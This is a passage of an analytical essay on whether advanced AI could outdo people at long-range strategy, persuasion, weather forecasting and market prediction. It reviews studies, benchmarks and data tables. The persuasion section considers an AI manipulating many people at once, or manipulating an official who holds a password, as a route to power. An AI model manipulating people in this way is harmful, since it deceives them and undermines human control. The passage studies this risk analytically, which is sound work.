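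They add that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. If every step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of 100-step plans reach the end, but only about 0.004% of 1,000-step plans do. A system rewarded only at the end would therefore hardly ever learn anything from the longer plans. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

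AI Impacts accepts part of this argument but thinks it needs correcting. Each further bit of intelligence brings less benefit as the horizon grows. The best possible performance doesn't necessarily require less skill, though, because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. On this view, the gap between people and machines may be smaller than one would expect, but nothing shows that it is close to zero.

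How far ahead an event is also tells us little about how predictable it is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict a pinball's path for a minute. Engineers and scientists also don't always have shorter horizons than executives. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof, while many companies focus on the next quarter.

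A long-term goal doesn't always require a long-term forecast. A supermarket chain can open three stores, see how they do and then decide about the next three. A cleverer executive could have an advantage in each of these decisions.

### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They think the AI-run firm would have little or no advantage. If they are right, a malicious AI with long-term plans would not have a decisive advantage over people with AI tools.

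An AI adviser in the first firm would explain its recommendations in terms people can check. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive would decide. An AI chief executive could instead follow a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of what happens in millions of possible continuations. The firm would have to follow the strategy blindly for years before seeing results. Barak and Edelman doubt that such elaborate plans would work in an unpredictable world, or that a sensible board would agree to them.

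This seems right about elaborate plans, but an AI executive might not need them. It could read every customer complaint, notice problems a week earlier and make thousands of ordinary decisions slightly better. Barak and Edelman could not rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, but they saw no evidence for one in 2022.

They also argue that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Undergraduates can understand quantum mechanics, which took many brilliant physicists years to discover. A human executive might likewise understand a strategy that only a machine could have found. But this is hard to reconcile with their definition of a long-term goal. If nobody can judge a ten-year strategy until the firm has carried it out, the executive can check the reasoning behind it but not whether it will work.

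Chess suggests that the human's contribution to human-AI teams may not last. Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Tournaments for these teams seem to have died out since programs got much stronger, presumably because the human no longer adds anything.

### Are leaders less intelligent than doctors?

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations. The table shows how far the average score in each occupation was above the average for all men.

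| Occupation | Cognitive score (standard deviations above average) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 | 513 |
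| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

The average head of a large firm scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor scored higher than about 88%. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But they count medicine among the jobs that need more cognitive skill, and doctors don't come from the top 0.1% either. Heads of large firms also score almost the same as lawyers, and executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, although running a bigger firm presumably involves more people and longer plans.

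How people get into these jobs could explain much of the rest. Medical schools choose students largely by grades, which are closely related to cognitive scores. Voters and boards also look for charm, stamina, contacts and experience. AI Impacts notes that the Swedish scores could reflect a trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma.

A simple model shows how leaders can have modest intelligence scores even if intelligence is very useful. If success as an executive depends equally on ten unrelated qualities, including intelligence, and firms choose their leaders from the 1% of people with the highest totals, the average leader will be only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. This is almost exactly the figure for heads of large Swedish firms. In the same model, a candidate ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, and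 average in everything else, would have a higher total than the average leader.

That candidate does well only because the model assumes that extra intelligence keeps helping at the same rate, an assumption Barak and Edelman reject. The Swedish data can't settle this, because the averages cover only a narrow part of the human range and don't show how useful much greater intelligence would be.

An executive can also hire economists, lawyers and engineers, so one person's score is a poor measure of how much intelligence goes into a firm's decisions. Leaders' modest scores therefore don't show that intelligence has little value in strategy. Relying on hired experts also fits Barak and Edelman's picture of a human leader advised by AI.

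Barak and Edelman answer one such objection in a footnote, arguing that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire more intelligent ones if it helped. The reply has some force, but it assumes that boards can tell what makes an executive successful. Another of their footnotes suggests otherwise. It cites Steve Jobs's different results at Apple and NeXT as an example of how poorly success carries over from one company to another, and Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, as a case where success and failure are hard to tell apart even in hindsight.

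### Ranking new ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) compared how well people and AI models predicted which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects were raising money in autumn 2025. People and models read the same anonymous 500-word summaries, which left out how much each project had raised so far. The researchers registered all the predictions before the results were known.

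About 20 models each compared every pair of the 30 projects, in both orders, and the researchers ranked the projects for each model by number of wins. They spread the same comparisons across 346 managers, who made three each, and combined the answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

The table shows how closely the rankings matched the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders were identical, and 0 is what guessing would give. The last column shows how much money a ranking's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

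| Ranking | Rank correlation with results | Share of top-five value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | more than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | less than 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 19% |

Gemini ordered about 79% of pairs correctly. Csaszar and colleagues report 60% for the best investor in one place and 67% in another. The 67% figure fits the correlation of 0.45 better.

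The managers ranked the whole list poorly but found the biggest successes about as well as the best models did. Their mistakes were mostly in ordering the mediocre projects. The projects raised between $10 and almost $482,000, so someone choosing five to back would have cared much more about finding the few big successes than about ordering the rest. The models' advantage over people therefore depends heavily on what the ranking is for.

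With only 30 projects, luck also matters. The difference between Gemini and the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, and picking the best of 20 models after seeing the results tends to overstate how good the winner is. But versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was probably not a fluke. In a second test, with 26 projects and no human participants, the correlations were slightly lower and the best models were mostly the same.

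The human competition was not very strong. Each manager received $7.50 and a small chance of a bonus, and the investors were MBA students or recent graduates. Experienced venture capitalists might have done better. Still, the models had no more information about the projects than the people did, so at least part of the people's error was reducible.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation to 0.67. Averaging usually improves forecasts by canceling out noise, but the researchers gave both rankings equal weight even though Gemini's was much better. A rough calculation from the published correlations suggests that even ideal weights would have given the investor's ranking almost no influence, because Gemini's already captured most of what the investor got right. The investor never saw Gemini's reasoning, so the result doesn't show what the two could have achieved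 by working together.

Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, tended to rank the projects better. The exam scores accounted for about a third of the differences between models. This is some evidence that better reasoning still improves predictions in a noisy field, though it comes from only 19 models.

None of this contradicts Barak and Edelman. The campaigns ended within weeks, and Barak and Edelman count choosing shares for next week as a short-term goal. To test their claim about long horizons, researchers would have to check which of these ventures are still in business in ten years.

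### Running a simulated business

Business decisions can take years to show results, so researchers also test AI systems by having them run simulated companies. In one early test, described in heise online's *AI as boss*, Cambridge researchers compared GPT-4o with 344 students and bank managers in a simulation of the American car industry. The model did better on the main business figures but performed badly during market shocks.

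Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 models on a business-school exercise in which a battery company must divide its money between its existing products and a new technology. Models generally improved over time, but those from the second half of 2025, including GPT-5, did worse than both earlier models and MBA students. These newer models tended to put too much into the existing business and too little into future growth.

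Longer simulations also test whether an agent can stick to a plan and learn from its mistakes. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) traces this research to a 2025 test in which an agent ran one vending machine and often lost track of what it was doing. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a start-up for a simulated year but can see only its last 20 turns, so it will keep working for clients who cheated it unless it writes down who they were.

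People have easily outperformed AI models in some of these tests. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models acted as the chief financial officer of a simulated company, and the company survived to the end in only 16% of their attempts. Five of the 11 models failed every time, while two experienced finance professionals did far better than the models.

In *MerchantBench*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run an online shop for a simulated year, using data on almost 99,000 real products. Each shop started with 3,000 yuan, including a deposit. Three people who had never run such a business finished with an average of 217,600 yuan. The best combination of model and software averaged 59,500, and a simple rule that stocked products from the daily market report made 24,500.

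Many of the machines' mistakes had nothing to do with unpredictable events. One agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, and did nothing in most of the remaining decision periods. Another misremembered when the year ended and stopped filling empty slots in its catalog with 83 days to go. Lack of persistence can't explain the whole gap, because one version of GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost as active as the people and still finished with only 40,900 yuan. The people were better at moving into more expensive goods as their cash grew, and at changing their products with the seasons.

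A more recent result is more favorable to AI agents. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave them 40,000 yuan and 20 vending machines to run for 180 simulated days. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with an average of 309,000 yuan. A rule-based program using standard inventory formulas finished with 211,000, and the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000. Each model had only three attempts in the same simulated world, and no people took part.

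The formulas beat four models, which fits Barak and Edelman's view that simple rules are hard to beat, but GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows that it was possible to do better than the rules. Its prices still earned, on average, about 30 yuan less per machine per day than the best prices the researchers found for the same stock. Over the whole period, the difference adds up to about 109,000 yuan, although better prices would also have changed the stock available later.

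These simulations show that skill can make a large difference over a long period even when demand is random. The online shops all faced the same kind of uncertainty, yet the people made several times as much as the best machine. However, each shop's year had 730 decision periods with quick feedback on sales. This is more like making many small decisions, where an advantage can accumulate, than making a single bet on where an industry will be in 15 years.

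A simulated market is also much simpler than a real one. The vending simulator's predictions of weekly sales at real machines were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for assuming that the last four weeks would continue. The researchers chose how simulated customers respond to prices instead of estimating it from the data. An AI that practised in such a simulator, the way Ataraxos practised Stratego, would probably learn some lessons that don't hold in a real business.

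Real companies also have rivals who react. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates some of this by having AI agents act as six coffee farmers, roasters and retailers that bargain with one another. But none of these studies tests a human executive with AI advisers against a firm run entirely by AI, the comparison Barak and Edelman care about. Researchers could make this comparison by giving the people in the online-shop test the same AI models as advisers.

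### Persuasion

Leaders also have to persuade others, and an AI much better at this could get people to carry out plans it couldn't carry out itself. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say people are already close to the limit in both persuasion and forecasting. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

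Barak and Edelman are skeptical too. They point out that a person's greater intelligence is of little use for getting a bone away from a dog or a toy away from a child. That is fair for a single attempt, but people also train dogs to drop bones on command by finding out over several weeks what works.

AI Impacts thinks chaos may protect people from one kind of manipulation, in which a superintelligence simulates a person's brain, tries thousands of messages on the simulation and uses the one that works best. If the brain is chaotic in the relevant ways, the simulation will soon stop matching the person. AI Impacts suggests that the limit on manipulation may therefore be fairly low. It proposes checking this against the most effective brainwashing people have ever achieved, but has not done so. But a persuader doesn't need a simulation to test messages. Advertisers try different messages on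 thousands of real people and keep the ones that work, and an AI that holds many conversations at once could do the same.

An experiment can measure persuasion without testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They discuss *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured how well language models could persuade people. In some of its tests, people only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to a model. In others, they had to give up something small, such as a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity voluntarily, so persuading them to donate doesn't show that AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its tests were unlike real situations.

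Tests with donations could still weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. If an AI far outperformed professional fundraisers, that would show that human persuaders are not close to the limit of persuasion in general. We would then need another reason to think they are close to it when they ask for something harmful. One possible reason is that people with a lot to lose may resist so strongly that no persuader, human or machine, often succeeds. Even a large relative advantage would then make little difference in a single conversation. For example, an AI that persuades four people in a thousand is four times as effective as a human who persuades one, but it still fails to persuade the other 996.

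It would be unethical to test the prediction by trying to talk volunteers out of their savings. A milder experiment could ask people to choose between two sealed envelopes, one containing $10 and the other $5, and reward human and AI persuaders whenever someone takes the $5. That would test deception, which is how swindlers usually get people to act against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't say whether deception counts. They also admit that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

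An AI's patience may matter a great deal in practice, because it can hold far more conversations than a human swindler has time for. If it persuades only one person in a thousand to do something harmful, it will still find about a thousand such people in a million conversations. A limit on how persuasive any one conversation can be therefore gives little protection when any willing person will do, but much more when the AI has to persuade one particular person, such as an official who holds a password.

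## The record in weather forecasting

Weather is the best-measured case of prediction in a chaotic system. Unlike people planning a company's ten-year strategy, weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, work from well-known physics, and have estimates of how far ahead anyone could forecast.

People reached the present standard with the help of supercomputers. To make a physics-based forecast, software first estimates the state of the whole atmosphere from satellite, balloon, aircraft and ground-station data. It then divides the atmosphere into cells, calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast day. For about 40 years, the useful range of forecasts grew by roughly one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. In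 the mid-latitudes, between the tropics and the polar regions, detailed forecasts are now useful up to about ten days ahead.

### Lorenz's argument for a limit

The simple horizon formula implies that every tenfold improvement in the starting measurements extends a forecast by the same amount, so precise enough measurements would allow a forecast of any length. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather is harder to predict than this. Small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form in an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometres wide develops over days. Errors in the smallest features therefore grow fastest and spread to larger and larger features until they ruin the whole forecast.

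The core of Lorenz's argument is that measuring ever smaller features extends the forecast by less and less. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an error in features 1,000 km wide takes five days to ruin the forecast. If forecasters measure those features perfectly and make errors only in features 500 km wide, the error must first spread to the larger ones. In the simplest theory of turbulence, each step up in size takes about 63% as long as the next, so this one adds only 3.1 days. Halving the size again adds 2 days, then 1.2, and so on. The total never exceeds 5 / (1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days, however fine the measurements.

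*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. According to the paper, Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model was poorly suited to measuring the limit because it left out important processes.

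Modern models give similar answers. In a 2019 study that Vonich and Hakim cite, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days, a gain of at most about five days. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reports that forecasts from another model gained four to five days when the starting conditions were almost perfect. Nearly all of that gain came from removing the first 90% of the error. Under the simple formula, reducing the error further, from 10% of today's level to 0.1%, would have added twice as many days as the first 90% cut.

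If these estimates are right, forecasters have already reached about two-thirds of the possible range, and a superintelligence could add about five days. It would probably need better observations to gain all five, though it might also learn more from the existing ones. But the estimates assume nearly perfect models, and they apply to the detailed weather at a given moment. Averages over many forecasts stay useful for longer, up to about 23 days.

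### What machine-learned models added

Since about 2022, AI models have offered a different method, and most of them have no equations of physics programmed into them. Developers train a neural network on some 40 years of reconstructed past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours later. To forecast further ahead, the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

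The table compares four of them with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has long led the field. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions and together give probabilities.

| AI model | Compared with | Measured gain | Computing needed for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast (2023) | ECMWF's best single forecast | Better in over 90% of tests | Minutes on one chip |
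| GenCast (2024) | ECMWF's ensemble | Better on over 96% of targets; 6–12 hours on cyclone tracks | Minutes on one chip |
| AIFS ENS (2025) | ECMWF's ensemble | Errors typically 5–15% lower; half a day to a day for rain | About 1,000 times less energy |
| WeatherNext 2 (2025) | ECMWF's ensemble | Temperature error 25% lower three days ahead | Under a minute on one chip for hundreds of forecasts |

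The gains for GraphCast and GenCast come from Google's summary of its own models. AIFS ENS is ECMWF's AI ensemble, which it has run alongside its physics-based one since July 2025. The energy figure comes from ECMWF (2025), and the gains in accuracy come from Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind presents the next generation of weather AI* reports the speed of WeatherNext 2.

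The 25% figure comes from a study done outside Google, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). The study's score extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature by adding up the squared errors on every question of the form "Will it be at most this warm?" Applying a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble reduced its error by 14%, so a much simpler method achieved more than half of the AI model's advantage.

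The gain in lead time is clearest for cyclones. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its model's three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and equates this to about a decade of ordinary progress. The newest model, WeatherNext 3, came out in September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* cites live tests by the company Brightband as evidence that WeatherNext 3 is the most accurate global model so far.

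These models need little computing power to run partly because they rely on work others have already done. The reconstructed weather they learn from required decades of observations and a physics-based model to combine them. AIFS also takes its starting conditions from the physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF tested a new version of that system, the first AIFS made errors up to 20% larger in temperatures near the ground. Retraining on the new data removed nearly all of the increase.

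Better methods improved forecasts within a few years in a field where thousands of specialists had worked for decades. But the improvements amount to hours or about a day of lead time, and none of these models comes close to useful daily forecasts 15 days ahead. The models are also narrow programs, so their results are only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could get from the same observations.

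### Records and other weak spots

The laws of physics still hold when a temperature record is broken, but a neural network that learned from past weather was trained on no examples beyond the record. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast and two other AI models on record heat, cold and wind. All three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and did worse than ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

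In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue that even a perfect model would underestimate records in such a test if it predicted the average of the possible outcomes. GraphCast's developers trained it to minimize squared error, which pushes its forecasts toward that average. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 40°C, and 39°C would be a record. A model that predicts the average will forecast 38°C. If a researcher looks only at the days when the record was broken, the forecast will always be two degrees too low, even though it gave the correct average.

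A fairer test is whether an ensemble gives records the right probability. Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat three days ahead was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles and found that they outperformed the physics-based ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. Their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Both comparisons of ensembles cover only 2022. Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined single forecasts for 2020 and found that checking them against a different reconstruction of the weather can reverse the models' rankings.

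Haiden and Chevallier report that ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics-based system but generally makes larger errors in their intensity. When a storm dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on the southern Alps in April 2025, both of ECMWF's ensembles predicted too little at the peak, and the AI ensemble seemed to fall further short. ECMWF thinks one likely reason is that its AI model divides the atmosphere into much larger cells than the physics-based system does.

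### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from the usual starting conditions and compared it with the actual weather. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a slight change to each starting value would alter the forecast's later error. They made small changes that reduced the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this many times. They first fitted two days of weather, then five, and so on up to 14. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and for 61 of them they continued up to 32 days.

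The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, yet they reduced the error in ten-day forecasts by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. In the 32-day runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by the standard measure for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill until day 33.

This matters for the supposed limit because no starting conditions should keep a forecast skillful for a month if errors in small features always ruin it within two weeks. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, which would make the atmosphere much more predictable than most meteorologists think.

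Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, since the corrections came from knowing the following weeks' weather. A forecaster could apply the average correction to every new forecast, but doing so reduced errors by only 1–2%.

The corrections also worked much less well in another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. This was partly because Pangu-Weather could not use all of the corrected data. But much of the correction was probably compensating for faults in GraphCast, and that part would not give a better estimate of the real atmosphere.

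A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, strengthens this suspicion. They slightly altered GraphCast instead of the starting conditions. Fitting about 90,000 numbers this way improved the ten-day forecast about as much as fitting the 10.8 million in the starting conditions. The fit was even better when they used a separate alteration for each day. They now say the risk of overfitting makes them less certain that the 30-day result reveals a longer limit.

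### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast and similar models leave out the rapid growth of small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. In physics-based models, smaller errors grow faster, which meteorologists call the real butterfly effect. In GraphCast, small errors settle into doubling about once a day, however small they are. The simple horizon formula then holds without Lorenz's limit, and each tenfold improvement in the starting conditions adds about 3.3 days to the horizon.

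That would make a month-long fit possible inside GraphCast even if it is impossible in the atmosphere. Someone who knows the path the weather took can keep refining the starting numbers until the model follows it, much as tiny corrections can steer a chaotic system. Vonich and Hakim needed more precise arithmetic to go beyond 14 days, which fits this explanation. They reply that the model followed real weather, not another run of itself, and that the starting conditions contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days they fitted. This makes pure memorization unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a lot of overfitting.

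Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small, fast features. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour at a time. Small errors grew in the one-hour version much as they do in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version. Some of this gap may exist because the one-hour version feeds its own errors back in 24 times as often.

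They think AI models forecast well because they learn how small features affect large ones on average, without reproducing the small features and their fast-growing errors. If so, leaving out detail helps make the forecasts better. It also means that these models can't show how long the real atmosphere stays predictable. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four newer models also failed to reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors.

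Physics-based models could be wrong in the opposite direction, by exaggerating how strongly small errors spread, so the two-week limit is not certain either. Daily forecasts made in advance that stayed useful for 20 days would be strong evidence against that limit.

### What an extra day is worth

A forecast's score doesn't measure how well people use the forecast. Suppose a harbor master can spend $1 million to protect her port from a storm that would otherwise cost $20 million. She should act whenever the chance of a storm is above 5%. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance on 100 occasions, about ten storms will come. Acting every time costs $100 million, while waiting for a forecast of 50% means never acting and losing about $200 million. The forecast's Brier score is the same in both cases. A superintelligence that could forecast no better than ECMWF might still save a great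 deal by making better decisions.

Meteorologists calculate a forecast's economic value using the ratio of the cost of protection to the loss it prevents. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the paper that introduced WeatherNext 2's method, makes this calculation for forecasts of cyclone tracks. The newer model's forecasts were more valuable than GenCast's at almost every ratio, and the gain was greatest for longer-range forecasts when protection was cheap relative to the loss.

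The value of a small gain in lead time also depends on how long people need to act. If a city takes 60 hours to evacuate, a reliable warning 48 hours ahead comes too late for some residents, but one 72 hours ahead leaves time for everyone.

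## The record in financial and prediction markets

Superior foresight is hard to show in a market, because a trader who finds a new pattern in share prices changes those prices by trading on it, and the pattern tends to fade. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so meteorologists can keep using the patterns they find. A market does test foresight quickly, though, since anyone who can predict prices better than other traders can start making money at once.

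A market price is harder to beat than a single expert because it already combines much of what many well-informed people know. Anyone who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it and push the price up. If people with good software are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, even a very capable AI should find little left to exploit. Alexander expects the opposite, writing on Astral Codex Ten that the moment when AI overtakes the best human forecasters will "look like AIs making crazy profits on prediction markets" and comfortably beating the stock market.

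### Why most fund managers lose to an index

Most professional fund managers fail to beat an index of the whole market after fees. In *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information*, deHaan (2025) reports that the average US share fund beat its benchmark by $2.8 million a quarter but charged $3.6 million in fees. If the $2.8 million is the gain before fees, the fund's investors would have done better with the benchmark.

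The average active investor's failure to beat index funds is weaker evidence of a ceiling on forecasting than it looks. Investors as a group own the whole market, so before costs they must earn the market's return on average, however good or bad their forecasts are. The economist William Sharpe pointed out in 1991 that the average actively managed dollar must therefore do worse than an index fund after costs. This would be true even if every investor were superintelligent. The few investors who consistently beat the market are more informative.

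### Medallion's small edge

Renaissance Technologies, the firm of the mathematician James Simons, started its famous Medallion fund in 1988. The fund uses computers to find short-lived patterns in prices. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, it returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, who analyzed these figures in a 2020 paper, said he had read thousands of papers on investment performance and never seen anything like it.

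Luck is a poor explanation for this record, although the best of thousands of funds would look impressive even if all of them were guessing. Even if an ordinary fund had a 70% chance of avoiding a loss each year, only about one in 63,000 would avoid one for 31 years in a row, and hardly any of those would average returns of 66% a year.

The fund's advantage on each trade was tiny. Econlib's *Wall Street Mysteries* reports that some of the firm's statisticians described bets that worked between 50% and 51% of the time, after trading costs. A trader who wins 50.5% of independent, even-money bets of equal size has about an 84% chance of being ahead after 10,000 bets and a 99.9% chance after 100,000.

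The 66% figure is easy to misread as the rate at which invested money compounded. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that the fund's original $20 million would have become $78 trillion by the end of 2018 if it had compounded at the reported yearly returns. The fund's total trading profit was only a little over $100 billion. It couldn't keep reinvesting its profits because its size stayed at about $5 billion from 2002 to 2009 and about $10 billion after that. The table uses Guo and Liu's figures, all before fees. The last column shows how fast an investor's original stake would have grown, counting the profits paid out but no interest on them.

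| Years | Fund size | Average yearly return on the money in the fund | Yearly growth of an investor's original stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2001 | $20 million to $3.8 billion | 53% | 52% |
| 2002–2009 | About $5 billion | 81% | 29% |
| 2010–2018 | About $10 billion | 72% | 25% |

Medallion earned higher returns after 2001 than before, but it couldn't invest much more money. Presumably its managers limited the fund because larger trades would have moved prices against them. Renaissance also ran larger funds for outside investors. These had many of the same advantages but had to place larger bets, and Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane", according to Institutional Investor.

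The Medallion fund's record shows that for three decades, prices contained patterns that nearly all other traders missed. This is evidence that skilled people in general were not close to the limit of what could be predicted. But Medallion's staff were also people with software, and they profited from a very large number of slightly better guesses about the near future. Their record is little evidence of whether anyone could foresee the economy five years ahead.

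### How much of a share's return is predictable

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020) compared many ways of predicting the returns on American shares. The best neural networks explained only about 0.4% of the variation in individual shares' monthly returns. Yet investors who followed the machine-learning forecasts would have made large gains, in some cases twice those from the leading older methods.

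An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a typical share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A model sorts shares into two equal groups, and the better group averages 1 point above the overall mean while the worse group averages 1 point below it. The model explains 1²/16², or about 0.4%, of the variation.

A trader who buys one share from the better group and bets against one from the worse group expects to gain 2 points, but the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of almost 23 points. She makes money in about 54% of months. If she does the same with 100 pairs, the expected gain is still 2 points but the standard deviation falls to 2.3, and she makes money in about 81% of months. Real shares often move together, so spreading the bets helps less than this in practice.

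Even the 0.4% is partly due to hindsight. Studies of this kind usually give the model signals that economists have already published as predictors of returns. For example, companies whose assets grow quickly tend to have poor returns afterwards, but researchers published this only in the 2000s, so an investor in 1990 was unlikely to have known to look for it. Economists are also more likely to publish signals that worked unusually well in the past, and some of that success was luck.

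In *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this advantage. They mechanically combined items from company accounts into more than 18,000 signals, without favoring any that had later become famous, and used the model to select among them based on past data. The table compares the resulting Sharpe ratios (return per unit of risk) with those of Gu and colleagues.

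| Signals given to the model | Same amount in every share | Larger amounts in larger companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published signals (Gu and colleagues) | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Mechanically generated signals (Li and colleagues) | 1.02 | 0.30 |

The gains were weakest among large companies, where big investors put most of their money. Trading costs reduced the average monthly return from 0.95% to 0.73% for the strategy that weighted all shares equally, and from 0.40% to 0.25% for the one that gave large companies more weight. Strategies that used only past returns lost money after costs. The peer-reviewed version, *Machine learning from a Universe of signals* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that the gains are real but considerably smaller than earlier studies found.

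When Li and colleagues gave their own model the published signals, its Sharpe ratio rose to as much as 3.68, so the difference came from knowing which signals to use, not from a weaker algorithm. That knowledge didn't depend entirely on luck. The company accounts were public in 1990, and a much better economist might have worked out from them, and from thinking about how managers behave, that firms that expand too fast disappoint their investors. The lower Sharpe ratios therefore measure what a mechanical search could find at the time, not the most that anyone could have found.

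It is also hard for a machine to practice in finance. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, stress how much finance differs from the fields where machine learning has done best. A Stratego program can play another million games overnight, but a trading program has to wait a month for another month of share returns. Those returns are mostly noise, and other traders may have changed their behavior by then.

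### An AI analyst that used only public information

The strongest claim that investors neglect public information comes from a study by Ed deHaan and three colleagues. As Walsh (2025) describes in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, they trained a model on market data from 1980 to 1990 to predict share returns from 170 variables, such as interest rates, credit ratings and the tone of companies' regulatory filings. Any fund manager could have used the same sources.

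The researchers then gave the model the actual holdings of about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020. Each quarter, the model ranked shares by predicted performance and replaced some of a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that ranked higher. It had to keep the fund's risk and number of shares about the same. After measuring the quarter's gains, the researchers reset the portfolio to the human manager's actual holdings for the next round.

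The changes added $17.1 million a quarter to the average fund's return, about six times the $2.8 million by which the managers had beaten their benchmarks. The model outperformed 93% of the managers. DeHaan told Fortune (2025) that his team first thought "This is not real" and spent a year looking for mistakes without finding any.

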